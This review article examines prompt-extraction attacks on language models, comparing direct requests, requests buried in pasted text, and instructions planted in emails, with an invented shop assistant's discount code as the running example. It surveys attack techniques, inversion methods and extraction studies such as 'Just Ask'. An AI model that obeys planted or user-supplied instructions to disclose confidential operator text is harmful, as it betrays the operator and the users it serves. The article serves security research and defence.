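# Extracting Secrets and System Prompts from Language Models: Direct Requests Compared with Hidden Instructions

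## Direct requests, buried requests and planted instructions

Companies that build products on a large language model, called operators, usually give the model private text before a customer types anything. This text, the system prompt, sets the model's role, its rules and the tools it may use, and sometimes contains a password or a price that outsiders should not see. Operators often include an instruction to keep part or all of the text private. Prompt extraction means getting the model to reveal it anyway. An attacker can ask for the text directly, or can put the request inside something longer, such as a letter or an email, that the model processes as part of another task.

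Security researchers generally classify both direct requests and hidden instructions as prompt injection. *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Rossi, Michel and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, ranks prompt injection first on its list of risks for language model applications.

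An invented online clothes shop can show the routes side by side. Its one assistant answers customers in a chat window and helps the staff with their email. The system prompt contains a discount code for the assistant to apply to staff orders and an instruction not to give the code to anyone outside the shop.

### How the model receives its input

A chat window shows a conversation as separate turns, but the model receives one long sequence. Before each reply, software gathers the system prompt, the conversation so far and any documents or tool results, and joins them end to end, with markers that label each part by role. It then splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and converts each token to a number.

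OpenAI documents one such format, called harmony, for its gpt-oss models. Every message has one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The names are slightly misleading, because what most people call the system prompt goes into the developer message, while the message labelled "system" holds settings such as the knowledge cutoff and the reasoning effort. An OpenAI software package converts a system, a developer and a user message into a single sequence of tokens.

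*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model generates text. The model converts the numbers into vectors, adds information about each token's position, and passes the result through layers that use self-attention to calculate how relevant the tokens are to one another. It then produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. The same procedure produces a reply that contains the discount code and a reply that gives the opening hours. The code is part of the sequence, so it can influence every new token.

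Villa and colleagues say that attention mechanisms do not distinguish instructions from untrusted data. This is true of the architecture, which has no separate channel for instructions, but it is too strong a claim about trained models, because developers train them to rank sources by role (the instruction hierarchy, or the "Chain of Command" in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*). However, this ranking is a learned tendency, and nothing in the computation enforces it.

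A notation for all this comes from Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct injections. They write the model's context as $C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$, where $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ the user's message and $d$ the set of data segments, such as web pages, emails and tool outputs. The model should follow the instructions in $s$ and $u$ and treat $d$ strictly as data. An attacker adds a text $x$ either to $u$ or to one of the segments in $d$, and looks for the $x$ that makes success most likely:

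$$\max_{x}\; p(x), \qquad p(x) = P(\text{the response to } C_x \text{ achieves } O)$$

Here, $C_x$ is the context with the attacker's text in it, and $O$ is the attacker's objective, which in the shop example is disclosure of the code. These symbols are slightly simpler than the original ones. A fixed yes-or-no test determines whether a response achieves that objective in violation of the rules. The formula contains a probability because a model's output is partly random, so the same message can fail once and work later.

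Experiments estimate this probability with an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Some studies divide by sessions of many attempts each, which gives higher figures for the same behaviour. Villa and colleagues add that an attacker needs only one success, so the average number of attempts needed, roughly $1/p$ for a success probability of $p$, is also a useful measure. Even at a success rate of 2 per cent, an attacker needs only about fifty tries on average, if the tries are independent. Whether an attacker gets that many depends heavily on the route of attack.

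### What the operator wants to keep private

A confidentiality instruction is a sentence in the prompt that tells the model not to reveal certain text. The text is usually either a short secret or the whole system prompt, and the difference matters when measuring a leak.

A secret here is a short marked string, such as the shop's code. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest, described in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, in which one challenge was to extract a hidden key from a prompt that told the model not to expose it. They chose such targets partly because a program can check whether the string appears in the output. This leaves little room for dispute, although a plain search misses a key that the model outputs in altered form.

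An attacker may extract only the opening paragraph of a system prompt, or a fair paraphrase of the whole, so researchers have to decide how much counts as a leak. Users can also infer some of the prompt from the product's behaviour. For example, a customer who sees the assistant decline every question about rival shops can guess the rule behind it. An instruction to keep the prompt confidential is itself part of the prompt, so it can leak too. Rossi and colleagues recount that when a user extracted the prompt of Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023, the chatbot's output included its internal name, Sydney, and the rule against disclosing that name.

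The harm from a leak also depends on what leaks. The shop can replace a leaked code in minutes, but a leaked prompt is harder to withdraw. Rossi and colleagues note that attackers can use what they learn from it to design later injections.

### Three attempts on one discount code

In a direct attack, the attacker talks to the model and asks for the protected text. For example, a customer opens a shop's chat window and asks for the staff code. She may ask plainly or invent a reason why she should have it. If the assistant declines, she sees the refusal immediately and can rephrase her request.

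Suppose the attacker instead pastes in a long letter of complaint about a late parcel and a torn coat, and asks the assistant to summarise it and suggest a remedy. She has put a request for the code in the middle of the letter. This is a buried request, an extraction request that the sender places inside a longer, mostly harmless prompt. She still sends the prompt and receives the answer herself, but most of the input is now a reasonable task that the assistant ought to carry out.

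The supplier makes his attempt without using the chat window. He emails the shop about delivery dates and includes an instruction for any AI system that processes the message to disclose the code. An employee then asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The supplier's instruction is an indirect injection, meaning one that a third party plants in material the model reads for someone else. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the typical case through three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an external source that the agent consults. The failure occurs when the agent follows text from that source as if it carried authority.

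| Case | Attacker | Victim | Place of the secret | Exit route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack: a customer asks for the code | The customer | The shop | System prompt | The chat reply, straight to the customer |
| Buried request: a customer places the request inside a long complaint | The customer | The shop | System prompt | The chat reply, straight to the customer |
| Indirect injection: a supplier's email carries the request while an employee asks for a summary | The supplier | The shop, and the employee whose assistant now works for someone else | System prompt | An outgoing email or web request, or the employee passing the summary on |

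The last column, the path by which leaked text reaches the attacker, gets too little attention. A customer who gets the assistant to reveal the code sees it immediately, so the model's failure is also the leak. When the supplier's planted instruction works, the code may appear in a summary on the screen of an employee who is entitled to know it, and the supplier gains nothing unless the assistant also sends it out. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes a full attack in which the attacker plants instructions, a user's query causes the system to retrieve them, and the model's tools carry data back to the attacker. One of its scenarios is a personal assistant that can read email, look up private data and send email, much like the one the shop's staff use. Counting how often a model follows planted instructions will therefore overstate the leaks from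 any product without tools that can send data out.

The supplier also gets little feedback. He cannot see the summary, and may never learn whether the assistant processed his message or why the attack failed, so the customer gains more from fifty tries than he would. But the supplier has the advantage of scale. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) observes that one poisoned resource compromises every consumer that takes it in, whatever effort the attacker spent.

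All three rows keep the secret in the system prompt so that only the route of attack varies. Published work on indirect injection often has a different target. Greshake and colleagues, for example, write about users' credentials, personal information and chat sessions. This material belongs to the user, and an operator's confidentiality instruction need not mention it. A success rate for stealing a user's mail is therefore better evidence of how readily models obey planted text than of whether they would have followed an instruction to keep a code private.

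### Where the line falls

The terms for these attacks are recent. According to Rossi and colleagues, researchers at the company Preamble found that GPT-3 was vulnerable to prompt injection by May 2022 and reported it privately to OpenAI, and a demonstration by Riley Goodside spread widely on Twitter that September. In November, Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, examined two attacks on GPT-3: goal hijacking, which turns the model away from its assigned task, and prompt leaking, which makes it output its own prompt. They were concerned with malicious users. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks by someone other than the user, remarking that everyone so far had assumed the user was doing the prompting. "Direct" then became the label for attacks by the user.

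The new term described an attack in which someone other than the user wrote the text and the system retrieved the material that contained it. Both are true of the supplier's email, but either can be true without the other, and later papers have tended to base their definitions on just one of them.

Some papers distinguish direct from indirect injection by where the malicious text sits. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), a benchmark for customer-service agents, calls an injection direct when the instructions are in the user's conversational input and indirect when they are in external content that the model consumes later. A few of its test messages refer to outside content but still count as direct, because the whole message arrives through the chat. Other papers go by who controls the channel. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) calls an injection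 direct when the attacker controls the user-visible input and indirect when the attacker controls external content that a benign system retrieves. In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, the attacker in the direct case is the user. Villa and colleagues start from the location of the malicious data and then describe each type by its adversary, as if the two always went together.

The tests of control and location can disagree about the customer's letter of complaint. She controls the chat, so her buried request is direct by the test of control. By the test of location, it is direct if the pasted letter counts as part of her message, but indirect if the letter counts as a separate document inside that message, and therefore as data. The second reading has good support. Damianakis and Psounis summarise several vendors' rules on which text carries authority, and "text quoted inside a user message"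 is in the bottom tier, alongside web pages, uploaded files and tool outputs. The user's own words rank well above that, in the middle.

The tests can also disagree the other way round. Greshake and colleagues describe an attacker who tricks people into pasting malicious text into a chatbot. Rossi and colleagues class this as indirect because the person entering the text is a victim, even though it arrives in the user's message. If the shop saves the customer's complaint word for word as a support ticket, and an employee's assistant later retrieves it, *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) would count it as indirect, because the paper gives support tickets as an example of a channel for planting text.

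Another criterion is who has authority over the decision. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) uses test cases in which the user names the record that settles a question and the attacker's text supports a different answer. In one case, a buyer claims a refund of $1,074.99 in the evidence, but the platform's order record authorises $899.99. In the clothes shop example, neither the customer nor the supplier has the authority to release the discount code, wherever they put the request.

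How an agent should treat an instruction in a document depends on the user's task, even when the text and its author stay the same. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a document containing a sentence that asks the reader to send a completed report to some address. The sentence is content to report if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. They also consider the sender, so the same instruction comes from an untrusted source when an outsider emails it and from a trusted source when a colleague does. Their taxonomy excludes instructions typed by the user, so a count based on it could easily miss buried requests too.

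The word "hidden" is also ambiguous, since it can describe either where a request is placed or whether it is concealed. Chang and colleagues use it for content that the agent receives but the user's view does not show, such as a comment in a web page's source code. The sentence in the complaint is visible to anyone who reads the whole letter. The supplier could leave its request visible or conceal it.

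Damianakis and Psounis report that the main standards bodies' lists of attacks have little in common beyond separating direct attacks from indirect ones. Papers define these two kinds so differently that a success rate for either is hard to interpret without knowing who wrote the attack text, where it was placed and whom the model was working for.

### How extraction differs from jailbreaking

People often call all of this jailbreaking. Rossi and colleagues noted in their 2024 survey that online forums used "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" almost as synonyms, and their own opening example of a prompt injection is a role-play that coaxes ChatGPT into explaining how to steal a car. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak as an attack on the model's safety training to get content that the model has learned to refuse. An injection, by their definition, overrides the instructions of an application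 or a user, so it requires such instructions to be present. They would therefore call much the same role-play a jailbreak if it were sent to a model with no system prompt. Extracting a confidential system prompt is one of their examples of an injection that breaks only the application's rules.

*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes a jailbreak, which disguises a malicious request as a harmless one, from an injection, which disguises user input as a system-level instruction. This distinction works poorly for extraction, because a customer who simply asks for the staff code is trying to get past the operator's rule without disguising anything.

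A discount code is harmless in itself, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives it no particular reason to withhold one. The model's only reason to withhold it is the operator's instruction in the prompt. A good record against jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep a secret. The techniques do overlap, though. Damianakis and Psounis include several that began in jailbreak research, such as assumed personas, in their catalogue of injections.

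## What theory says an instruction to keep a secret can achieve

When a customer asks for the discount code, the operator's instruction not to reveal it makes the model more likely to refuse and less likely to give the code. This effect can be very large in a well-trained model, but the instruction still only changes probabilities.

With access control, by contrast, the shop's till software would hold the code and apply the discount only for someone logged in as staff. No message from a customer could get the code out of the assistant, because the assistant would never have received it. In the shop example, the assistant has to read the code to apply it to staff orders.

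### What remains in the model's state

One might hope that the model could read the code and then discard it while answering an unrelated question. A theorem by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, rules this out for the model's internal state. It concerns the vector $r(s;\theta)$ that a transformer with parameters $\theta$ computes at the last token of a prompt $s$, and from which it derives the probabilities for the next token. If the parameters start out random, then after any finite number of training steps, with probability one,

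$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

Two shop prompts that differ only in the discount code therefore leave the model in different states, even if both produce the same reply about opening hours. The proof relies on the model being a very smooth function of its parameters. As a result, the parameter settings at which two prompts produce the same state form a set of measure zero, and training cannot move the model into that set. The guarantee does not cover quantized models, whose parameters have been rounded to save memory, as is common. The theorem also sets no minimum distance between the two states, so the difference may be far too small to show in the replies, which are all a customer sees.

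Experiments on refusals of harmful requests provide some evidence that a model can still produce suppressed text. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 undisguised harmful requests on Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. The evaluator model found no successes when Llama gave one response per request, but found at least one success for half of the requests when it gave 100 responses to each. The paper calls this "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion". One half may be too high, because the evaluator has many more chances to wrongly count a success when it judges 100 responses per request.

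### When a secret counts as leaked

Measuring the probability of a leak requires a definition of one. Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in the Machine*, write an interaction as a transcript $\tau_n = (x^{sys}, x^{usr}, a_1, \dots, a_n)$. It consists of the system prompt, the user's request and everything the model then produces, including its calls to tools. For a secret string $s$, a leak occurs if

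$$\exists\, a_i \in \tau_n : s \subseteq a_i$$

Here, $s \subseteq a_i$ means that the secret appears in $a_i$ as an unbroken run of characters. The formula doesn't include the exit route, but Evertz and colleagues state in the text that the attacker must be able to observe the message, so a code that appears only in an employee's summary doesn't count.

Suppose the shop's code is 4821. The definition gives these verdicts on five possible replies to a customer:

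| Reply | Leak by the definition? | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|
| "The code is 4821." | Yes | The code |
| The number written out in words | No | The code |
| The digits in an encoded form that she can reverse | No | The code |
| "It ends in 21." | No | Half of the code |
| "Your order number is 748213." | Yes | Nothing about the code |

The partial hint reduces 10,000 possible codes to 100. This reveals half of the information in a random four-digit code, measured in bits, but the definition does not count it. The last row shows the opposite error, which is very unlikely with longer secrets.

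Evertz and colleagues chose a fixed string as the secret because it is hard to judge whether a model has disclosed something sensitive when it paraphrases or summarises. They describe the test as a "conservative lower bound" because a system that cannot protect one fixed string is unlikely to protect anything more complicated. A high leak rate is therefore more informative than a low one about how well a system protects sensitive information.

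For a long system prompt the definition is nearly useless, since a copy with one changed comma would not count. Researchers use graded scores instead. BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share, and cosine similarity compares numerical representations of their meaning. Token F1 combines precision $P$, the share of recovered tokens that belong to the original, with recall $R$, the share of the original's tokens that the attacker recovered:

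$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If an attacker produces 150 tokens and 120 of them match tokens in a 200-token prompt, then $P = 0.8$, $R = 0.6$ and $F_1 \approx 0.69$.

The same extraction can score high on one measure and low on another. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) reconstructed real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store with a cosine similarity of about 90 out of 100 and a BLEU score of about 6. They prefer cosine similarity because someone who wants to clone an app needs only a prompt with the same overall meaning. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) leave out cosine similarity because it tends to be very high whatever the method, and their objection seems right for comparing attacks. None of these scores suits a short secret, because a reconstruction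 that gets only a four-token code wrong in a 200-token prompt still has an $F_1$ of 0.98.

### Repeated attempts

Let $p$ be the probability that a single attempt produces a leak. The attempt fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one leak is

$$P(\text{at least one leak}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

For $p = 1\%$ and $k = 100$, the chance that every attempt fails is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so the chance of at least one leak is about 63 per cent. After 300 attempts it is about 95 per cent. A model that leaks the secret in only 1 per cent of attempts is therefore poor protection against anyone who can make a few hundred attempts.

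Real attempts are rarely independent. Within one conversation, the model's input includes its earlier refusals, which may make the next refusal more or less likely. If the software always picks the most probable token, sending the same message in a new conversation should produce the same reply. An attacker who revises her wording changes the probability each time. The formula then becomes $1-\prod_j (1-p_j)$, where $p_j$ is the chance that attempt $j$ succeeds given all earlier ones failed.

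An average leak rate can also mislead, because some prompts are much easier to extract than others. If half of all shops have assistants with $p = 2\%$ and the other half have assistants that never leak, the average is 1 per cent. After 100 attempts on each shop, only about 43 per cent of them have leaked, but putting the average into the formula would give 63 per cent. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in jailbreaking data on 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over all prompts usually approached complete success much more slowly, because a few prompts were very resistant. Using a published average in the formula will therefore tend to overstate how many systems leak under repeated attempts, although a patient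 attacker may do very well against a weak one.

The formula describes the customer in the chat window better than the supplier. She can use each reply to raise $p$. The supplier gets little feedback, though he may reach many readers. In *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), for example, the attacker chooses the planted text before seeing any output and does not change it afterward.

The supplier's chance of success with each assistant is the probability that it discloses the secret, multiplied by the probability that the disclosed text then reaches him. If these are 5 per cent and 20 per cent, his chance is 1 per cent, and a message read by 1,000 assistants will produce ten leaks on average. If the assistants all run the same model with similar prompts, the message may work on many of them or on none. The average is still ten, but the chance of at least one leak can be far lower than if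 the attempts were independent. The ten leaks would also come from ten different victims. To get one particular shop's code, the supplier has only one attempt each time that shop's assistant reads one of his emails.

### Leakage without a request

Unlike the attacks described so far, language model inversion doesn't require the model to output the protected text. It trains a second model, called an inverter, to predict a hidden prompt from the outputs that prompt produced.

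In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried to recover prompts from the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token. They first replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia texts. This changed the probabilities slightly even when the word was far from the end, mostly among very unlikely tokens. They then trained an inverter, a model that reconstructs a prompt from the probabilities that follow it, on about two million examples. They also put hidden prompts in the system message of Llama-2 Chat with an instruction not to divulge them. None of their 20 handwritten extraction requests recovered a prompt exactly, whereas the inverter recovered 23 per cent of prompts to the chat model exactly.

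Nazir and colleagues used the probabilities from many successive tokens instead of one, because a model may reveal parts of its prompt only later in a reply. Zhang and colleagues did not use probabilities. They asked ordinary questions about what an assistant could do, collected 64 short answers, and trained an inverter to reconstruct the system prompt from them. An operator could not filter out these queries, because normal users ask the same things. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate text backwards, from a single answer to the user prompt that produced it.

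| Work | What the attacker needs to see | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Probabilities for all possible next tokens, at one step | 27% of short prompts to Llama-2 7B |
| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities for several thousand tokens, at each of many steps | 60% of coding prompts to Llama 2 Chat |
| Zhang and colleagues | 64 text answers | 21% of short prompts to Llama-2 Chat |
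| Suhail and colleagues | One text answer | 65% of short prompts to Qwen3-0.6B, 17% to Llama 2 7B |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | The model's internal vectors at every position | All, by proof |

These percentages come from different models and sets of prompts, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Most are also for short user prompts, and system prompts have proved much harder to extract. Nazir and colleagues reached a token F1 of 34 to 38 per cent on two collections of system messages before further training. Zhang and colleagues scored 74 per cent on system prompts that GPT-3.5 wrote for the study, but 38 per cent on real ones.

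Some of these methods also assume more realistic access than others. A customer in a chat window sees the model's answers but not its probabilities. Developers who use a model through a programming interface can sometimes work out the probabilities with a setting that makes chosen tokens more likely, though Nazir and colleagues note that a provider can block their attack by removing that setting. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) assumes that an attacker can collect several answers for a system prompt, but only one for another user's prompt. Morris and colleagues had concluded that the only foolproof protection was to return only text and generate it without randomness. Later results from text alone make that advice look too optimistic.

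A model that refuses every request for its system prompt can therefore still reveal much of what the prompt contains. Whether it also reveals the discount code depends on whether the code affects its ordinary answers. For a question $u$, a reply $y$ gives away nothing about the code if its probability is the same whatever the code is:

$$P(y \mid c, u) = P(y \mid c', u) \quad \text{for all codes } c, c'$$

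A question about opening hours comes very close to meeting this condition. A rule against discussing rival shops cannot meet a similar condition, because its purpose is to change the replies. The more an instruction shapes a product's behaviour, the more people can infer about the instruction from that behaviour.

The experiments support this distinction. Morris and colleagues found that their inverter had difficulty with proper nouns. It rebuilt the structure of a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* but made it about Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. A random code should be harder still to recover, since nothing else in the prompt helps to predict it. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method may miss exact details and any part of a prompt that their questions do not trigger. In their example, an assistant changes role when a user types a certain keyword, and without that keyword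 the inverter would recover only the first role.

An attacker with exact probabilities is in a stronger position and could in principle recover the code. Nazir and colleagues show that these probabilities generally determine the model's last internal vector up to a linear transformation, and Nikolaou and colleagues prove that this vector identifies the whole prompt, including the code. But Nikolaou and colleagues' efficient algorithm needs the vectors at every position, and they leave recovery from only the last vector to future work.

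### What cryptographic definitions add

Cryptographers call a system secure when every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of breaking it. A guess at a random 128-bit key succeeds with probability $2^{-128}$, so even a billion guesses would almost certainly fail. A confidentiality instruction has no comparable guarantee. Several researchers have tried to apply cryptographic methods to prompt attacks.

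*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) uses cryptography to verify where each piece of text came from and whether anyone has altered it. These checks protect the text's integrity but do not keep it secret. They could help software recognise the supplier's email as outside material, but verifying that the request for the code came from the customer does not stop the model from answering it.

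Villa and colleagues propose a more general definition in the form of a game. The attacker submits a prompt and, in some versions, the surrounding context. A predicate $\varphi(\text{prompt}, \text{context}, \text{result})$ then determines whether the result is acceptable, and the attacker wins if it is not. If $c$ is the probability of an acceptable result when nobody is attacking, the attacker's advantage is

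$$\text{Adv} = P(\text{attacker wins}) - (1-c)$$

The system is secure to level $\varepsilon$ if no efficient attacker has an advantage greater than $\varepsilon$. Subtracting $1-c$ excludes failures that would have happened without the attacker.

Villa and colleagues argue that every confidentiality problem reduces to making sure that $\varphi$ holds. The difficulty is then in writing $\varphi$. The definition by Evertz and colleagues gives an easy version, which accepts any result that does not contain the string. A predicate that also caught paraphrases, encodings and hints would be much harder to write. The game also lacks a system prompt that the operator wrote and the attacker cannot see, because its context is either chosen by the attacker or empty. It would need such a prompt before it could measure the safety of a discount code.

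The paper proves that confidentiality and usefulness conflict for training data. A strict privacy standard requires that nobody can tell which of two examples a model learned from, but a classifier of cats and dogs is useful only if it learns from its examples. The shop's code is in the prompt, so this result does not apply to it.

Villa and colleagues also discuss an earlier impossibility theorem about filters that check a model's output. Its proof constructs an altered model that hides a message in innocent-looking text. The filter cannot decode the message, but the judge of harmfulness can. They point out that the proof assumes the filter has no access to the standard for judging output harmful. A program that searches replies for the exact code does have that standard. Replies containing an encoded copy of the code are closer to the theorem's setting, but a customer can only ask the shop's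 model to encode the code, not replace the model with an altered one. The theorem therefore does not establish a minimum failure rate for confidentiality instructions.

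## Controlled tests of direct requests for the system prompt

Someone who extracts a system prompt from a live product usually can't check it, because the operator keeps the original private. In a controlled test, researchers write the prompt themselves, attack the model, and compare the extracted text with the original. They can also run the same attack with and without a confidentiality instruction to see how much difference it makes.

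### Early measurements

In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) tried to extract 853 hidden prompts from 11 models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama-2-chat. (This is a different team from Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, who trained the inverter described earlier.) The researchers attacked each prompt with up to 105 messages, each in a new conversation. They wrote five, all variations on a request to repeat the text so far, and had GPT-4 write 100 more by paraphrasing those five.

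The attacker then had to choose among up to 105 candidate texts. Language models can write a plausible system prompt for almost any product, so a fluent answer is weak evidence that the text is real. The researchers trained a small language model on 16,000 extraction attempts to estimate how much of the real prompt each candidate contained, given the other candidates. They reasoned that a model is unlikely to invent the same text repeatedly. The attacker guessed the candidate with the highest estimate. On most models, more than 90 per cent of the guesses that this method marked as reliable were correct.

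A guess counted as a success if it contained at least 90 per cent of the prompt's tokens in their original order. By this measure, the attack recovered 68 per cent of prompts from Alpaca-7B (the most resistant model), 86 per cent from GPT-4 and 95 per cent from the largest Llama-2-chat model. When a guess had to contain every sentence word for word, the attack recovered 63 per cent of prompts from GPT-4.

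The paper concludes that "prompts are not secrets". However, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito did not tell the models in these tests to keep anything private, so the figures show only what a model does with an unprotected prompt. They also claim that confidentiality instructions are inadequate, and their evidence for this comes from live products. Bing Chat had a rule against discussing its instructions, but it output them in Japanese when asked to. The same request in English failed, probably because a filter caught the English text. Claude 3 Sonnet produced a close match to a version of its prompt that was already public, with three sentences missing and one added. The same differences appeared in several languages, so Anthropic may have changed the prompt in the meantime.

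These cases show that a model can reveal its prompt despite an instruction not to. They don't show how much the instruction helped, because nobody tested the same products without it. A later survey, *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), also leaves this unclear. It found that over 80 per cent of applications leaked prompt content, and that about 52 per cent of the developers whose applications leaked had included defensive instructions. The instructions may have helped a lot if nearly all the developers whose applications didn't leak had included them, but they made no difference if only about 52 per cent had.

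Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, tested a small Llama-2 model with and without a sentence asking it not to disclose its instructions. With the sentence, the share of prompts recovered in full fell from 37 to 29 per cent, but the standard deviation was 16 percentage points in both conditions, so the drop may be noise. The style of request made a much larger difference. Requests that openly asked for the prompt recovered 2 per cent of prompts in full, compared with 37 per cent for requests that concealed their purpose. GPT-4 did not show this gap between the two styles of request.

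### Three levels of protection on newer models

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, used a language model agent as the attacker and gave it 28 hand-designed techniques. Half use a single message, such as role-play, a claim of authority, flattery or a request for a different output format. The other half take several turns, for example starting with a small request and working up to a large one. After each attempt, the agent updates its record of what has worked on that target. It favours techniques that have worked well but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried.

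The researchers gave known system prompts to four models that were current in January 2026. They ran the attack with no protection, with one sentence asking the model not to share its configuration, and with a warning of about 2,500 characters that described the attack families and gave the model a refusal to use. They scored how closely the extracted text matched the true prompt in meaning, with 1 being a perfect match.

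| Model | No protection | Plain instruction | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain instruction lowered average similarity by 6 per cent and the detailed warning by 18 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5, similarity rose by 0.016 under the plain instruction. Zheng and colleagues suggest that such instructions can sometimes increase vulnerability, but so small a rise is weak evidence for that. They give no margins of error for these figures, but when they repeated their attack three times on each of six other models, the standard deviation was usually between 0.05 and 0.09. The safest reading is that the plain instruction had no detectable effect on Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, and perhaps a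 real one on Grok 4.1 Fast.

The detailed warning helped all four models, but the experiment does not show why. The warning was far longer than the plain instruction, described the configuration as confidential, and gave the model an exact reply to use. Any of these differences could have produced the improvement, even without the list of attacks.

The "true" prompts are a bigger problem, because a model could score well by ignoring the system prompt and describing itself as usual. The researchers built these prompts from the same models' responses to the agent in an earlier phase of the study. A typical prompt contained the model's name and developer, principles such as helpfulness and honesty, and a list of things to refuse. Companies train their models to behave in roughly this way and to describe themselves in these terms.

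To measure this effect, the researchers would have needed to attack the same models without giving them the prompts, and the paper reports no such test. It treats the fact that every score stayed above 0.5 as a sign that attackers can still extract substantial information, but that conclusion needs a baseline. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of how high the baseline could be. In an attack on an agent that operates a smartphone, the output was a general text about virtual assistants with none of the real prompt's keywords, yet its similarity to the real prompt was scored at 0.61. The two papers used different programs to measure similarity, so the scores are not directly comparable.

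*Just Ask* reports in its design notes that earlier versions of the test put secrets such as access keys inside the system prompts. The researchers dropped these secrets because they "proved impractical to extract" and because real prompts rarely contain them. The notes give no figures, but it seems that an attacker who could get the gist of a prompt had much more trouble getting an exact string out of it. This matters for the shop's discount code, which is also an exact string.

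### Invented system prompts

The best-known claim in *Just Ask* is that the agent extracted the system prompts of all 41 commercial models it attacked. The researchers did not have the true prompts for most of these models, so they defined success by consistency. They measured how similar the answers were when the agent repeated a technique ($C_{\text{self}}$) and when it used different techniques ($C_{\text{cross}}$), and counted a success if

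$$\frac{C_{\text{self}} + C_{\text{cross}}}{2} \geq 0.7$$

The result depends heavily on the threshold. All 41 models pass at 0.7, 73 per cent at 0.80 and 46 per cent at 0.85. The paper is also inconsistent. According to a caption, the researchers recorded self-consistency for only two models, but the table lists a value for every model.

Consistency is also weak evidence that an answer came from a system prompt. In the paper's worked example, a model twice describes itself as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant that declines harmful requests. The two descriptions have a similarity of 0.89, so they count as a successful extraction. But a model with no system prompt could have learned to give the same answers in training.

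Zheng and colleagues also graded the quality of the extracted text. Only 2 per cent was verbatim, all from one model, Grok. Another 29 per cent had detailed structure and specific rules. The remaining 68 per cent gave basic identity and generic guidelines, as one would expect from models describing their training.

It is unclear how many of the 41 models had a system prompt to extract. The researchers reached them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. Developers who use a model this way normally write the system prompt themselves. If they don't, the company hosting the model may add a short one, or there may be none. By the paper's count, 29 of the 41 were open-weight models or community modifications of existing models. Such models generally come without confidential product instructions, though some insert a default line.

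Several of the answers look more like products of training than copies of a prompt. Eleven models named the wrong developer. Step3, made by StepFun, named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI as its developer depending on how the agent asked. The researchers attribute these errors to training data contaminated by other companies' models. That is plausible, but it also suggests that the identities these models gave did not come from a system prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 denied having a verbatim document to share, and the researchers recorded a success after further questions produced a fuller description. Their longest extraction, from GPT-5.2-codex, ended after 11 turns with a template that the agent had requested as a fictional example.

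The checks against known prompts are more convincing. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, and the extracted version had a similarity of 0.89 to it. The extracted version included product details, such as the name of a subscription, that a generic description would probably lack. For one component of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the extracted prompt had a similarity of 0.94 to text that other people had recovered from the software package. The similarity was 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI, two programming assistants with public source code.

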